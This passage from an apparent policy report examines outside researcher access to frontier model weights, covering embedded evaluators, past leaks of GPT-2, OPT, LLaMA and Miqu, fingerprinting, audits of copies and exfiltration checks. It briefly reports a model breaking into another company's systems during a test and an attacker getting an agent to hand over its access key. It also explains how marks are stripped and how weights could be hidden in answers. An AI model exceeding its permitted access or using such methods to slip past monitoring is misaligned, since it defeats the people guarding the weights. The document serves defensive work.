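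METR also requires hardware-backed logins, restricts most services to approved devices and limits which programs its computers can run. These measures helped it earn a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which covers whether controls are suitably designed on a given date, not whether they worked over the following months. The policy dates from February 2026, before the embedded arrangements. On a company laptop, the company's controls provide most of the protection for files, and METR's rules matter mainly for what its staff remember and discuss.

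No technical control stops a researcher who has worked inside two companies from remembering what they learned. Whoever arranges the access should ask for the names of everyone on each project and for a gap before anyone moves from one developer to another. These gaps make projects harder to staff, since few people have the skills for this work. Researchers who have worked inside several companies are also best placed to notice when one lacks a safeguard the others have.

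Outside researchers should be screened as strictly as employees with the same permissions. The European code described earlier requires background checks on contractors who might obtain the weights. METR checks its staff's backgrounds and references when it hires them. OpenAI must approve each embedded member of Transluce and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company could misuse a conflict-of-interest check to keep out a critic, so the agreement should define what counts as a conflict and require written reasons for a refusal.

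When a researcher leaves, the host needs to close their accounts, take back the laptop, cancel access keys, stop any jobs still running and delete the model variants made for the study. The evaluator has to tell the host promptly when one of its staff resigns mid-project, because the host's personnel system will not show it. METR closes accounts as part of its normal process and uses periodic reviews to catch any it missed. A host can review its own permission lists in the same way. To protect what the researcher learned, the host depends on confidentiality terms like Greenblatt's and on cooling-off periods, which OpenAI's protocol includes.

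### Narrow scopes, redactions and the dismissals at OpenAI

The main complaint about OpenAI's programme is that it falls short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says the assessors have very narrow scopes. She adds that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

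OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Weight security does not explain the limits on conversation, because talking to an engineer or reading Slack does not give anyone a copy of the weights. A company can fairly worry that Slack messages contain trade secrets and unrelated staff matters. It could address this by opening selected channels to assessors, who could then learn about problems they had not thought to look for.

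OpenAI also decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests during its six weeks. If they disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Publishing this makes a refusal embarrassing for OpenAI but doesn't prevent one.

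A company that can end access may also influence evaluators without refusing any of their requests. When Greenblatt described his arrangement, he argued that outsiders with deep access avoid many of the conflicts of interest that employees have. A critic replied that most of the conflict remains, because anyone who hopes for another contract has a reason to hold back. They did not resolve the disagreement. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, and Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. Under either measure, evaluators still depend on the company for access. Public funding and guaranteed access might do more, and Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support both.

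METR could freely share its top-level conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning.

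OpenAI's terms limit what outside researchers can publish in different ways. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will give the committee its unredacted findings, but cannot publish any results about internal-only models. That rule would be a poor fit for a university group that needs publications, since it could spend six weeks on an unreleased model and be unable to publish a paper. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of Apollo's agreement. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time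 to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short, fixed delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use.

Embedded work also depends on employees feeling safe talking to outsiders. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had fired three of its safety researchers, accusing them of passing confidential material to an outside AI safety group. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni published an open letter a week later. They denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that used to be normal there. OpenAI answered that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

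EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) adds that the researchers considered their work with outside safety groups part of their jobs, while OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that they broke its rules for handling sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, but the case shows that employees can lose their jobs over a disagreement about what they were allowed to share.

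Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. OpenAI's list of approved contacts is more restrictive, but the people on it know they may talk. A company could combine the two approaches by naming the subjects that any employee may discuss with the embedded researchers, the few that need approval first, and a person who can decide unclear cases the same day. Weight files, passwords and access keys belong on a separate list of items that no employee may hand over informally. The company should put these rules in writing before the first researcher arrives and promise not to punish anyone who follows them.

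## Sharing weights under an agreement

Instead of embedding researchers at the company, a developer can send them the weights and rely on a contract. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a developer can no longer monitor or restrict a copy once somebody has downloaded it. They are arguing against publishing frontier weights, but the point applies equally to a copy sent to one trusted university. The university has at least signed an agreement, and the history of such agreements since 2019 gives some idea of how much protection they offer.

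### GPT-2 and its four partners

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company published only the smallest of four versions because it feared misuse such as fake news and impersonation. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then gave four research groups early access to larger versions. Cornell University studied how readily people believe the model's text, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect the model's text after fine-tuning.

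Partners received the model itself, a secure interface for generating text, or both. Cornell's study needed only generated text, while the Texas study needed fine-tuning. OpenAI did not publish which partner received which form of access.

The agreement limited each partner to its own list of approved uses, barred it from passing the model to third parties, and required it to get permission before publishing derivative works. Each partner had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit manuscripts 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The agreement ended automatically after the evaluation period, and each partner's liability was unlimited. The published summary contains no terms on storage, security incidents or deletion.

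OpenAI reported no leak, and it published the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November 2019. The case was a weak test of the agreement because partners had little to gain from leaking. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*.

### OPT-175B and its hundreds of recipients

Meta tried the same idea on a much larger scale in 2022 with OPT-175B, a model of 175 billion parameters. *GPT-Free* describes it as an approximation of GPT-3 with comparable accuracy. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply. By late July Meta (2022) had received more than 4,500 requests and approved 668 organisations in 49 countries, including about 300 universities. Staff checked each request by hand and gave priority to applicants with earlier publications, an institutional email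 address and a detailed research plan. Successful applicants then received a download link.

Meta had little control over the OPT-175B weights after sharing them. Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) prohibited commercial, military, surveillance and biometric uses, but it allowed recipients to copy and distribute the model for non-commercial research if they attached the licence. The agreement did not regulate storage or require recipients to report a security breach. Meta could end the licence at any time by giving notice, but the agreement did not explicitly require recipients to delete their copies afterwards.

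An undated Hugging Face page, *OPT 175B NumPy*, presents a copy of the weights that a user converted to another format on personal hardware, outside Meta's application process. This is hard to call a leak because the licence allowed distribution for research. The licence also let an employer sign for its staff, so 668 approvals could cover many thousands of people.

### LLaMA and Miqu

In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society. In early March, an anonymous 4chan user posted the 7-billion- and 65-billion-parameter versions as a torrent, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023). People who download a torrent share pieces of the file with one another, so there is no central copy for the owner to take down. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers, according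 to Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

The grant in Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* used the same wording as OPT's, including the right to distribute the software for non-commercial research. A recipient who gave a copy to a colleague at another university could have argued that the licence allowed it, but that argument would not cover a torrent open to everyone. Hurel and colleagues classify the case as accidental exposure and cite two US senators who criticised Meta for not restricting access to the model. Meta did not intend the exposure, but somebody chose to post the files, and security training and encrypted disks would not have stopped that person.

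A model that the French company Mistral shared with a customer also leaked. In January 2024 a user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and people noticed that it answered much like Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He said it was a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2. Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, and did not demand the model's removal. The terms the customer signed are not public.

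| Model | Recipients | Main terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Four research groups | Approved uses only, no third parties, automatic end | No reported leak; OpenAI published the model |
| OPT-175B, 2022 | 668 organisations by July | Non-commercial; distribution for research allowed | A converted copy on Hugging Face |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Approved researchers, officials and civil society | Worded like OPT's licence | Public within weeks |
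| Miqu, by January 2024 | Early-access customers | Not public | Public; Mistral blamed a customer's employee |

### Why the outcomes differed

The number of recipients explains part of the difference. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, as assumed earlier for fifty research teams, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 4% with four recipients and 99.9% with 668. Even if careful screening cut each recipient's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one leak among 668 recipients would still be about half.

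The model's value to outsiders and the number of people who can run it also matter. At two bytes per weight, OPT-175B takes up 350 gigabytes, and Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) put the hardware needed at 16 data-centre graphics chips. The smallest LLaMA takes up about 14 gigabytes, and 4chan users were soon claiming to run LLaMA on their own machines. The trillion-parameter model would be as hard for hobbyists to run as OPT. That gives a frontier developer little protection, because the thieves it worries about most are states and rival companies, which have the hardware.

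People with access to model weights may be tempted to leak them even if the developer plans to publish them soon. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and meant to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A developer that shares weights should ask whether it could accept their publication within weeks.

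In these cases, who had permission to use the files probably mattered more than the security of the recipient's network. According to Mensch, someone with legitimate access leaked Miqu, and encryption does not protect files from a person who holds the key. How the 4chan user obtained LLaMA is not publicly known. A recipient of frontier weights would face professional thieves as well as enthusiasts, so it would also need security as strong as the developer's.

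Neither Meta nor Mistral got its leaked model back, but the Miqu leak was easier to trace than the LLaMA leak. If every approved researcher downloaded an identical LLaMA file, no one could tell from the torrent whose copy it was. Mistral had watermarked its model and publicly attributed the leak to one customer's employee, though Mensch did not explain how Mistral had established this.

Developers that keep their models closed have offered most researchers much less than a copy of the weights. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) surveyed six such developers in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* and found that researchers often could not get base models or families of related models, and that deeper access was unavailable. Most of the newer arrangements described earlier, including Google's double-blind test and the embedded teams at Anthropic and OpenAI, let researchers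 work with the model without receiving its weights.

### What the agreement should contain

A contract binds only the people who sign it. Somebody who downloads a leaked model has promised the developer nothing, so most clauses have to do their work before a leak:

| Clause | What to specify | What it can do once a copy is out |
|---|---|---|
| People and machines | Every user and administrator by name; every machine by serial number | Shorten the list of suspects |
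| Storage | Encrypted disks, decryption only in memory, no automatic backups | Nothing for the leaked copy |
| Onward transfer | No copies or logins for anyone not named, including colleagues | Support a claim against the recipient, but not against later downloaders |
| Fine-tuned variants | The same protection as the original; a list of every saved file | Show which variants may also have leaked |
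| Publication | A fixed review period and narrow grounds for refusal | Nothing; it restrains only honest researchers |
| Incident notice | A report of any suspected loss within hours | Give the developer time to respond |
| End and deletion | A date, and deletion of every copy including backups | Prevent further leaks from the same recipient |

For the university in the earlier example, the first clause would list six administrators as well as the four researchers, because the administrators can also read the files. Hurel and colleagues add a security assessment of the recipient before access begins and a ban on logging a model's outputs to train another model.

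Incident reporting deserves more attention than it usually gets. The partners' monthly updates to OpenAI would be far too slow for reporting a theft, since a terabyte can cross a fast connection in 13 minutes. A prompt warning lets the developer contact websites that might host the file, alert other recipients and prepare its own service for attacks that use the stolen weights. Unlimited liability discourages such warnings, because a university that suspects a leak and faces ruinous damages has a strong reason to stay silent. No university could pay for the loss of a frontier model in any case. A better agreement would cap liability for recipients who report quickly and cooperate, and keep heavy penalties for concealment.

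Terms borrowed from ordinary software contracts can also be unsuitable for sharing weights. The GPT-2 agreement could end early only if a partner failed to remedy a serious breach within 30 days of written notice, or if one side gave 30 days' notice. A leak of weights can't be remedied, so the developer should be able to suspend access the same day, while the two sides find out what happened.

A clause on fine-tuned variants depends heavily on the recipient's honesty. Stanford researchers built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and held back its weights while they discussed releasing them with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* points out the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model freely while conscientious researchers kept to the rules. The clause is still useful because it reduces the number of files that can leak. It should require researchers to store variants as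 adapters, which are kept separate from the base weights, wherever the study allows, and treat any file that merges the two as a full copy of the model.

A developer can back up the end date with technical controls. If the university runs the model only inside a trusted execution environment, and the developer releases the decryption key separately for each session, the developer can end use by withholding the key. This is much stronger than a promise to stop, but it is not a guarantee at a site where insiders could carry out the memory attacks described earlier. If researchers hold the weights as ordinary files, the developer depends on the files being deleted and on whatever evidence of deletion an audit can provide.

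OpenAI's old publication terms are still a reasonable template. They gave OpenAI a fixed period to review the manuscript and allowed it to refuse publication only on safety grounds. The agreement should also specify who decides what counts as a safety ground, since a developer might be tempted to stretch the term to cover embarrassing results.

### How a fingerprint works

A fingerprint makes each recipient's copy slightly different, so that a leaked file can be traced to the copy it came from. One method adds a faint pattern to the weights. The toy layer's weights are 1.0 and 0.5 for "yes" and 0.5 and 0.5 for "no". The developer gives recipient A the secret pattern (+, −, +, −) and recipient B the pattern (+, +, −, −), then adds 0.01 to each weight marked + and subtracts 0.01 from each weight marked −. A's copy then holds 1.01, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.49. For the input (2, 1), it still gives "yes"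 a probability of 73%.

When a copy turns up online, the developer subtracts the original weights from the copy's weights, multiplies each difference by the matching sign in a recipient's pattern and averages the results. If A's pattern scores 0.01 and B's scores 0, the copy came from A.

Suppose A leaked the copy after the single fine-tuning step from the first section, which moved the "yes" weights up by 0.054 and 0.027 and the "no" weights down by the same amounts. A's pattern still scores 0.01, but B's now scores 0.04. The developer would accuse the wrong recipient because, with only four weights, the fine-tuning happens to resemble B's pattern.

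A real matrix has enough weights for such coincidences to average out. Suppose a matrix has 100 million weights, the mark is 1% of the typical size of a weight, and fine-tuning moves each weight by 10% in directions unrelated to the pattern. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of weights, which is 10,000 here, so the error is 0.001%, a thousandth of the mark. Severe compression might introduce errors as large as the weights themselves, but if those errors were unrelated to the pattern, the mark would still be about a hundred times the random error.

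That calculation assumes the thief does not try to remove the mark. A thief can reorder the numbers inside the model without changing its behaviour, which scrambles the pattern until the developer works out the new order. A new model trained on the old one's outputs would not carry the pattern at all. Recipients can also compare copies. Wherever two copies differ, the midpoint is the original weight, so two cooperating recipients can remove the mark from about half of the weights, though the mark in the other half still identifies both. With ten cooperating recipients, only one weight in 512 would still carry the mark, and after the fine-tuning described above the score would be only about twice the random error.

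A second way to fingerprint each copy is to train it to give a secret response to a secret prompt. The developer can check for this response through a chat window, which helps if a thief sells access to the model without publishing the weights. But each recipient's copy needs extra training, and later fine-tuning may overwrite the response.

Casper and colleagues survey marks in both model outputs and model weights, and are cautious about how long they last. Watermarks meant to identify a model's output can become undetectable after the model is compressed, fine-tuned, pruned or merged with another model. Some marks in the weights are hard to remove, but distillation or a combination of changes can still defeat them. No standard benchmark covers realistic sequences of changes, such as compression followed by fine-tuning. A thief smuggling the weights out would probably use that sequence,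 so developers should test their own mark against it before relying on it.

Adding a mark to the weights takes few resources. The server can apply each recipient's pattern during the download, so the developer does not have to store 668 marked copies for 668 recipients. The developer should deposit the patterns with a neutral party beforehand. Otherwise an accused recipient can claim that the developer invented the pattern after the leak. Even a deposit cannot rule out that one of the developer's own staff leaked the marked copy.

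The mark also identifies only the leaked copy, not the person responsible. A hacker may have stolen that copy from a careful recipient, so the developer also needs the named lists in the agreement to trace the person. The developer can read a pattern in the weights only if it obtains the leaked file, so this kind of mark does little to deter a government that steals a model and keeps it secret. Fingerprints don't prevent copying, and they mainly deter people like the employee who leaked Miqu, provided that they know about the mark.

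### Older, smaller and altered models

A developer unwilling to risk its best model can share a less valuable one. An older model is the easiest choice because it already exists, and a thief gains little from it once public models can do as much. Unlike public models, it was trained with the company's own methods, so outsiders can use it to study how a particular kind of refusal training works or to develop tools that the company can later run on its current model.

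Researchers cannot learn from an older model how the newest one behaves, including whether it recognises tests. If the developer built the newest model by training the older one further, the two will have similar weights, and attacks developed on the older one may work on the newest. The developer should check whether the models are related in this way before it treats a retired model as harmless.

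Smaller models are useful for studying how behaviour changes with size. Meta let anyone download OPT versions of 125 million to 30 billion parameters, trained on the same data with similar settings. Only the largest OPT model required an application.

GPT-2 offers some evidence of what tests on smaller versions of a model miss. In Cornell's surveys, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, people rated the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the one with 774 million 6.72 and the one with 1.5 billion 6.91, so on credibility the second-largest model was a good stand-in for the largest. Solaiman and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in how often the two largest versions produced biased output, except for bias towards English and Latin script. But software had more trouble detecting the largest model's text. Researchers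 could tell which findings carried over only because somebody had tested the full model, and the GPT-2 versions were far closer in ability than a frontier model and its smaller version are today. Developers could sensibly let outsiders work freely on the small model and run their final tests on the large one through the developer's interface.

Altering the frontier model before sharing it is harder. Unlearning is a poor basis for sharing, since a few steps of fine-tuning reversed most of the methods that Che and colleagues tested. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems more durable. Casper and colleagues cite recent work in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks and used less than 1% of the computing power for training. Filtering did not work for OpenAI's gpt-oss. It appears to work better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics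 or for behaviors such as refusing harmful requests. Filtering is especially awkward for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

Filtering the data may be cheap, but the developer has to train a separate model on what remains, which for the trillion-parameter model means paying for a second full training run. Outsiders could then study deception or test awareness in the filtered model with less risk of helping a weapon maker. They could not use it to measure the dangerous abilities, and they would have to show that any odd behaviour they found also occurred in the unfiltered model.

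The developer can also share most of the model and keep some layers on its own servers. If it kept a tenth of the trillion-parameter model, the university would receive 900 gigabytes that could not produce an answer without the missing layers. Researchers could read and steer the layers they held. The developer could log every run and end the arrangement by refusing to run its layers.

The two sites would have to exchange activations for every token, which would slow the work. The exchange would also give the researchers matching inputs and outputs for the hidden layers, which is what an attacker needs to reconstruct or imitate those layers. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have easily rebuilt small hidden portions of small models in experiments. Nobody yet knows how much harder this becomes as the model or its hidden share grows. Until someone measures this, a developer should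 treat the 900 gigabytes as if they were the whole model.

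## Auditing who and what can reach the weights

Permissions, contracts and export caps protect the weights only if they work in practice, and outsiders usually have only the company's word that they do. After Llama 2 came out, for example, Meta committed to limiting access to its unreleased frontier weights to people "whose job function requires" it, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. An auditor cannot test that commitment without knowing who decides what a job requires. A numerical claim is easier to check. Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model states that fewer than fifty people can read its weights.

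### What "fewer than fifty people" leaves out

The developer bases its claim on the permission list for the folder that holds the production model, which names 38 employees. The claim is true for that folder. But five administrators run the service that releases decryption keys and could release one to themselves. Three more people operate the backup system, and four researchers and six administrators at a university can read a copy the developer sent there. If these groups don't overlap, 56 people can read the weights.

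Several of these terms can be read too narrowly. "People" may mean employees only, which leaves out automated accounts. "Read" may mean opening the file, which leaves out anyone who can run their own code on a machine with the weights loaded. "Its weights" may mean the released version, which leaves out checkpoints and fine-tuned variants. Brundage and colleagues call this last mistake "portfolio blindness". An audit can correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled and still miss a riskier internal checkpoint, or weights the company has moved to a customer's data centre.

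A claim that covers these cases is longer:

> On 1 December 2026, at most 60 named people, inside or outside the company, could read, copy or decrypt any copy of the model's weights, run unreviewed code on a machine that had them loaded, or give someone else these abilities. "Any copy" includes checkpoints, full fine-tuned variants, compressed versions and backups, wherever they are. The company keeps two separate lists, one of automated accounts with these abilities and one of accounts that can obtain activations, gradients or log-probabilities.

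The date matters because permissions change every week. Interface users need a separate list because they cannot copy the weights. Counting them with those who can would hide changes in the number of people able to copy the weights, which is the most important figure.

### The copy register and the records to check it against

Under the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories keep a registry of the devices and locations where they store weights. Auditors also need a list of files, because one device can hold ten variants. Each entry in this copy register should give an owner, a location, a hash, a purpose and an end date. An entry for a research variant might list the head of the interpretability team as the owner, research storage server 12 as the location, testing whether a probe detects a planted fault as the purpose, and 31 January 2027 as the end date. The auditor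 can get a first idea of which entries to expect from the host's estimate of new copies, made before it granted access.

The hash identifies a file even after somebody renames it, but a compressed, fine-tuned or re-encrypted copy will not match any entry, so the auditor also has to search by size. A compressed copy of the trillion-parameter model might be only 144 gigabytes, and somebody could have split it into a thousand small files, so the search should add up what each account and folder holds.

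The company wrote the register, so the auditor compares it with records kept for other purposes. A scan of the company's storage finds unregistered files, but only in storage the company knows it has. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's brain* lists misconfigured systems among the sources of extra, unmonitored copies of weights.

The key service provides a second check, because every machine that loads an encrypted copy has to request the key. If the register and the study plans account for 40 loads of the enclave copy in a month, but the key service released the key 43 times, somebody has to explain the other three. This check misses any file saved without encryption.

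Permission lists show who could have opened each file. The auditor has to replace every group with its members' names, add the people who can edit the groups, and compare the result with personnel records to find anyone who has left. Signatories to the Code set up alerts for when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device. An auditor can test these alerts by copying to such a device a dummy file of random numbers that the system treats as weights.

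### Two claimed copies and seven real ones

Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model says that two copies exist, one in production and one in a research enclave. The example counts a stored file and the machines that load it at the same site as one copy, since a busy service would otherwise add hundreds. The audit finds the following:

| File | Size | In the company's count? | Record that reveals it |
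|---|---|---|---|
| Production copy | 1 TB | Yes | Register |
| Enclave copy | 1 TB | Yes | Register |
| Helpful-only variant | 1 TB | No | Permission list of a testing team |
| Variant with a planted fault | 1 TB | No | Storage scan |
| Adapter merged into the base model | 1 TB | No | Key released for an unregistered file |
| Backup of the production copy | 1 TB | No | Catalogue of the backup system |
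| Copy shared with a university | 1 TB | No | Log of outgoing transfers |
| Two adapters | 6.4 GB each | No | Storage scan with a lower size limit |

There are seven full copies and two adapters, so the company missed five full copies and both adapters. A thief could run any of the seven copies without the others. The adapters belong in the register too, because one of them might remove the model's refusals.

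The gaps in this example arose from ordinary work, without anyone lying. The testing team considers its variant an experiment, the backup system copies whatever is in the folder, and the person who merged the adapter wanted the model to run faster. An auditor should expect most gaps to arise this way and should ask which routine process created each unregistered file, because that process will create more.

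The count may still be too low. The transfer log records one file sent to the university, but only an inspection there will show how many copies the university has made.

### Sampling sessions and adding up bytes

The auditor then checks how researchers used their access. Suppose the auditor reads 300 sessions, chosen at random from the 10,000 run in a year, and finds no improper export. If 1% of all sessions had contained one, a sample of that size would miss them all about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%.

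One per cent of 10,000 sessions is 100, and a single session is enough to steal the weights. If only one of the 10,000 was a theft, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read 9,500. Sampling works well for checking habits, such as whether staff record the purpose of each session or whether reviewers really look at outgoing files, but it can't show that nothing was stolen.

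A computer can add up the bytes sent out in every session, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on a sample. The auditor compares each account's total with what its study needed. The probe study needed 120 megabytes, so a session that sent out 144 gigabytes would be obvious even if nobody read its contents.

A random sample will almost certainly miss someone who takes the compressed model in one session, but the byte count will catch them. Someone who stays under the allowance of 395 megabytes a day, calculated earlier for a research interface, needs about 365 sessions. A sample of 300 sessions out of 10,000 will almost certainly include several of those, though the reviewer still has to recognise pieces of a matrix among genuine activations. Adding up the account's bytes over the year also reveals the theft, unless the thief spread it across many accounts.

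Both checks assume the logs are accurate. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined in its six days at OpenAI were spoofed. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should treat their observability tools, the software that records what AI systems do, as security-critical infrastructure. An auditor can compare the interface's log with byte counts from the network equipment, preferably equipment run by a different team. An intruder would then have to alter both records in the same way to hide an export.

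Developers that sign the Code also promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission. An audit that relies on reading sessions could break this promise, so the access agreement should set out beforehand what the auditor may read. The simplest rule is that the auditor sees the account, time, machine and byte count for every session, and opens the contents only with the evaluator's consent or in the evaluator's presence.

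### Trying the accounts that should no longer work

The auditor should try to log in with every expired account, because a list of closed accounts may be wrong. A script can do this in minutes, so sampling is unnecessary. The test should cover passwords, access keys, remote-login keys and any tokens that each account issued to other software. The auditor should also check that one live test account can log in, because a broken login page would refuse every account.

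An incident at METR shows why checking passwords alone is not enough. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud server protected by a Google login. A flaw in the app, which an AI had largely written, silently turned off the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its access key and got it, then installed a separate remote-login key to be able to return. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits that the model's developer had given METR for free.

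The stolen key worked only on public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive ones. But the same thing could happen to an account with access to a closed model. An auditor who tried only expired passwords would have missed both the lack of a login requirement and the extra key, so auditors should also try to connect without credentials and search for login keys that nobody registered.

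METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use huge numbers of tokens and produce many strange error messages. The key had no spending limit, and the usage dashboard did not show some users the requests the developer refused for exceeding its rate limits. A host can avoid this by basing each account's limit on the study plan. The probe study has 2,000 prompts, so its ten-thousandth request should set off an alarm even if the host's other customers send millions.

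### Inspecting the recipient's systems

Some controls are outside the developer's reach. Hurel and colleagues, whose matrix of access types and risks appeared earlier, also list controls for each risk. They make the developer responsible for all the technical ones, and the developer and the evaluator jointly responsible for nearly all the procedures and contract terms. The table gives a selection for four risks, and its last column adds evidence that an auditor could ask for:

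| Risk | Technical controls | Procedures and contract terms | Evidence for the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Enclaves; environments that block exports | Session review; staff screening; duty to destroy data | An attempted export that fails |
| Accidental exposure | Enclaves; tools that detect outgoing data | Security training; incident notification | A search of the recipient's storage for model data |
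| Credential compromise | Multi-factor login; hardware keys; minimal permissions | Monitoring for odd behaviour; security assessment before access | The response to a staged suspicious login |
| Access persistence | Automatic expiry | Termination checklists; search for dormant accounts | Failed logins with expired credentials |

The list has no row for model manipulation, although Hurel and colleagues rate that risk as high when someone can change a model's internals. An auditor can partly fill the gap by comparing the production model's hash before and after each study. If the hash has changed without a corresponding release, somebody has altered the file.

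Recipients make mistakes that their paperwork does not show. Willison (2026) quotes Meta's explanation of how its Muse Spark model broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta said Irregular, the outside firm running the test, had misconfigured the environment, which gave the model internet access. An auditor could have found the misconfiguration beforehand with the connection test described for enclaves.

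In METR's second incident, in May 2026, a bug in a public tool for viewing transcripts let outsiders query unpublished results. The database behind the tool was supposed to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but someone had accidentally included some output from sensitive ones. An independent researcher reported the bug. Attackers had also probed the tool, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or reached private data. METR had taken the tool offline early in the attack, then put it back a few days later without noticing the problem. An inspection should therefore check what a database contains, whatever its label, and check again when a service comes back online.

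For the copy at the university, the auditor would compare the machines' serial numbers with the agreement, list everyone with administrator rights, and look for the weights in the backup system. The audit should also cover response times. METR has automated workflows that escalate security alerts left unresolved for 12 hours. That may be reasonable for an organisation that mostly uses models through interfaces. But a site that holds weights can lose them within minutes, so its monitoring system has to stop a large transfer automatically when it raises an alert.

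### What counts as evidence of deletion

When a study ends, the recipient normally sends a statement that it has deleted its copies of the weights. The statement has legal value, but an auditor can ask for better evidence of deletion if the developer planned for it.

The strongest method is to destroy the encryption key. If a copy has only ever been on disk in encrypted form, and only one key opens it, destroying that key makes the copy unreadable, along with any forgotten backups of it. The Code helps because its signatories keep encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that can hold keys and use them without revealing them. The auditor checks that the key had no backup, watches its destruction, and then asks the staff to try to open the file, which should fail.

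This works only if each copy has its own key. If the three variants in the example shared a key with the production copy, the company could not destroy that key without losing the model its customers use. The developer has to assign a separate key when it creates each variant.

Destroying a key does not remove copies that someone has already decrypted and saved, so the auditor should repeat the storage scan after the deletion date, check the log for loads that ran longer than expected, and look for files left by crashed programs. Deletion is harder to verify when recipients held unencrypted files. They can wipe or destroy the disks whose serial numbers are in the agreement, but they cannot prove that no other disks held copies.

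Since training examples can help somebody rebuild a helpful-only variant, its register entry should also say what happens to them when the variant goes.

### Weights hidden in a model's answers

Logs and byte counts will not reveal an intruder who controls the server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. The defence against this relies on how a model picks its words. In the toy model, "yes" has a score of 2.5 and "no" a score of 1.5. The server adds a separate random number to each score and picks the word with the higher total. If the random numbers are 0.2 for "yes" and 1.1 for "no", the totals are 2.7 and 2.6, and the model answers "yes".

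The draws come from a starting number called the seed. Anyone with the seed, the prompt and the model can repeat the calculation and see that the answer should have been "yes", so a server that answers "no" to send a hidden 1 produces a mismatch. But graphics chips do not all round numbers identically, and a gap of 0.1 between the totals is small enough for an honest server to get the other answer occasionally.

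In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) calculated how much information can still be hidden in this normal variation. In their method, a trusted server separate from the one that answers customers reruns the responses and scores how plausible each token is. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, this limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the output while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of tokens. For a 1-terabyte model whose service sends out about a terabyte a day, that raises the minimum time to steal the weights from about one day to more than 200.

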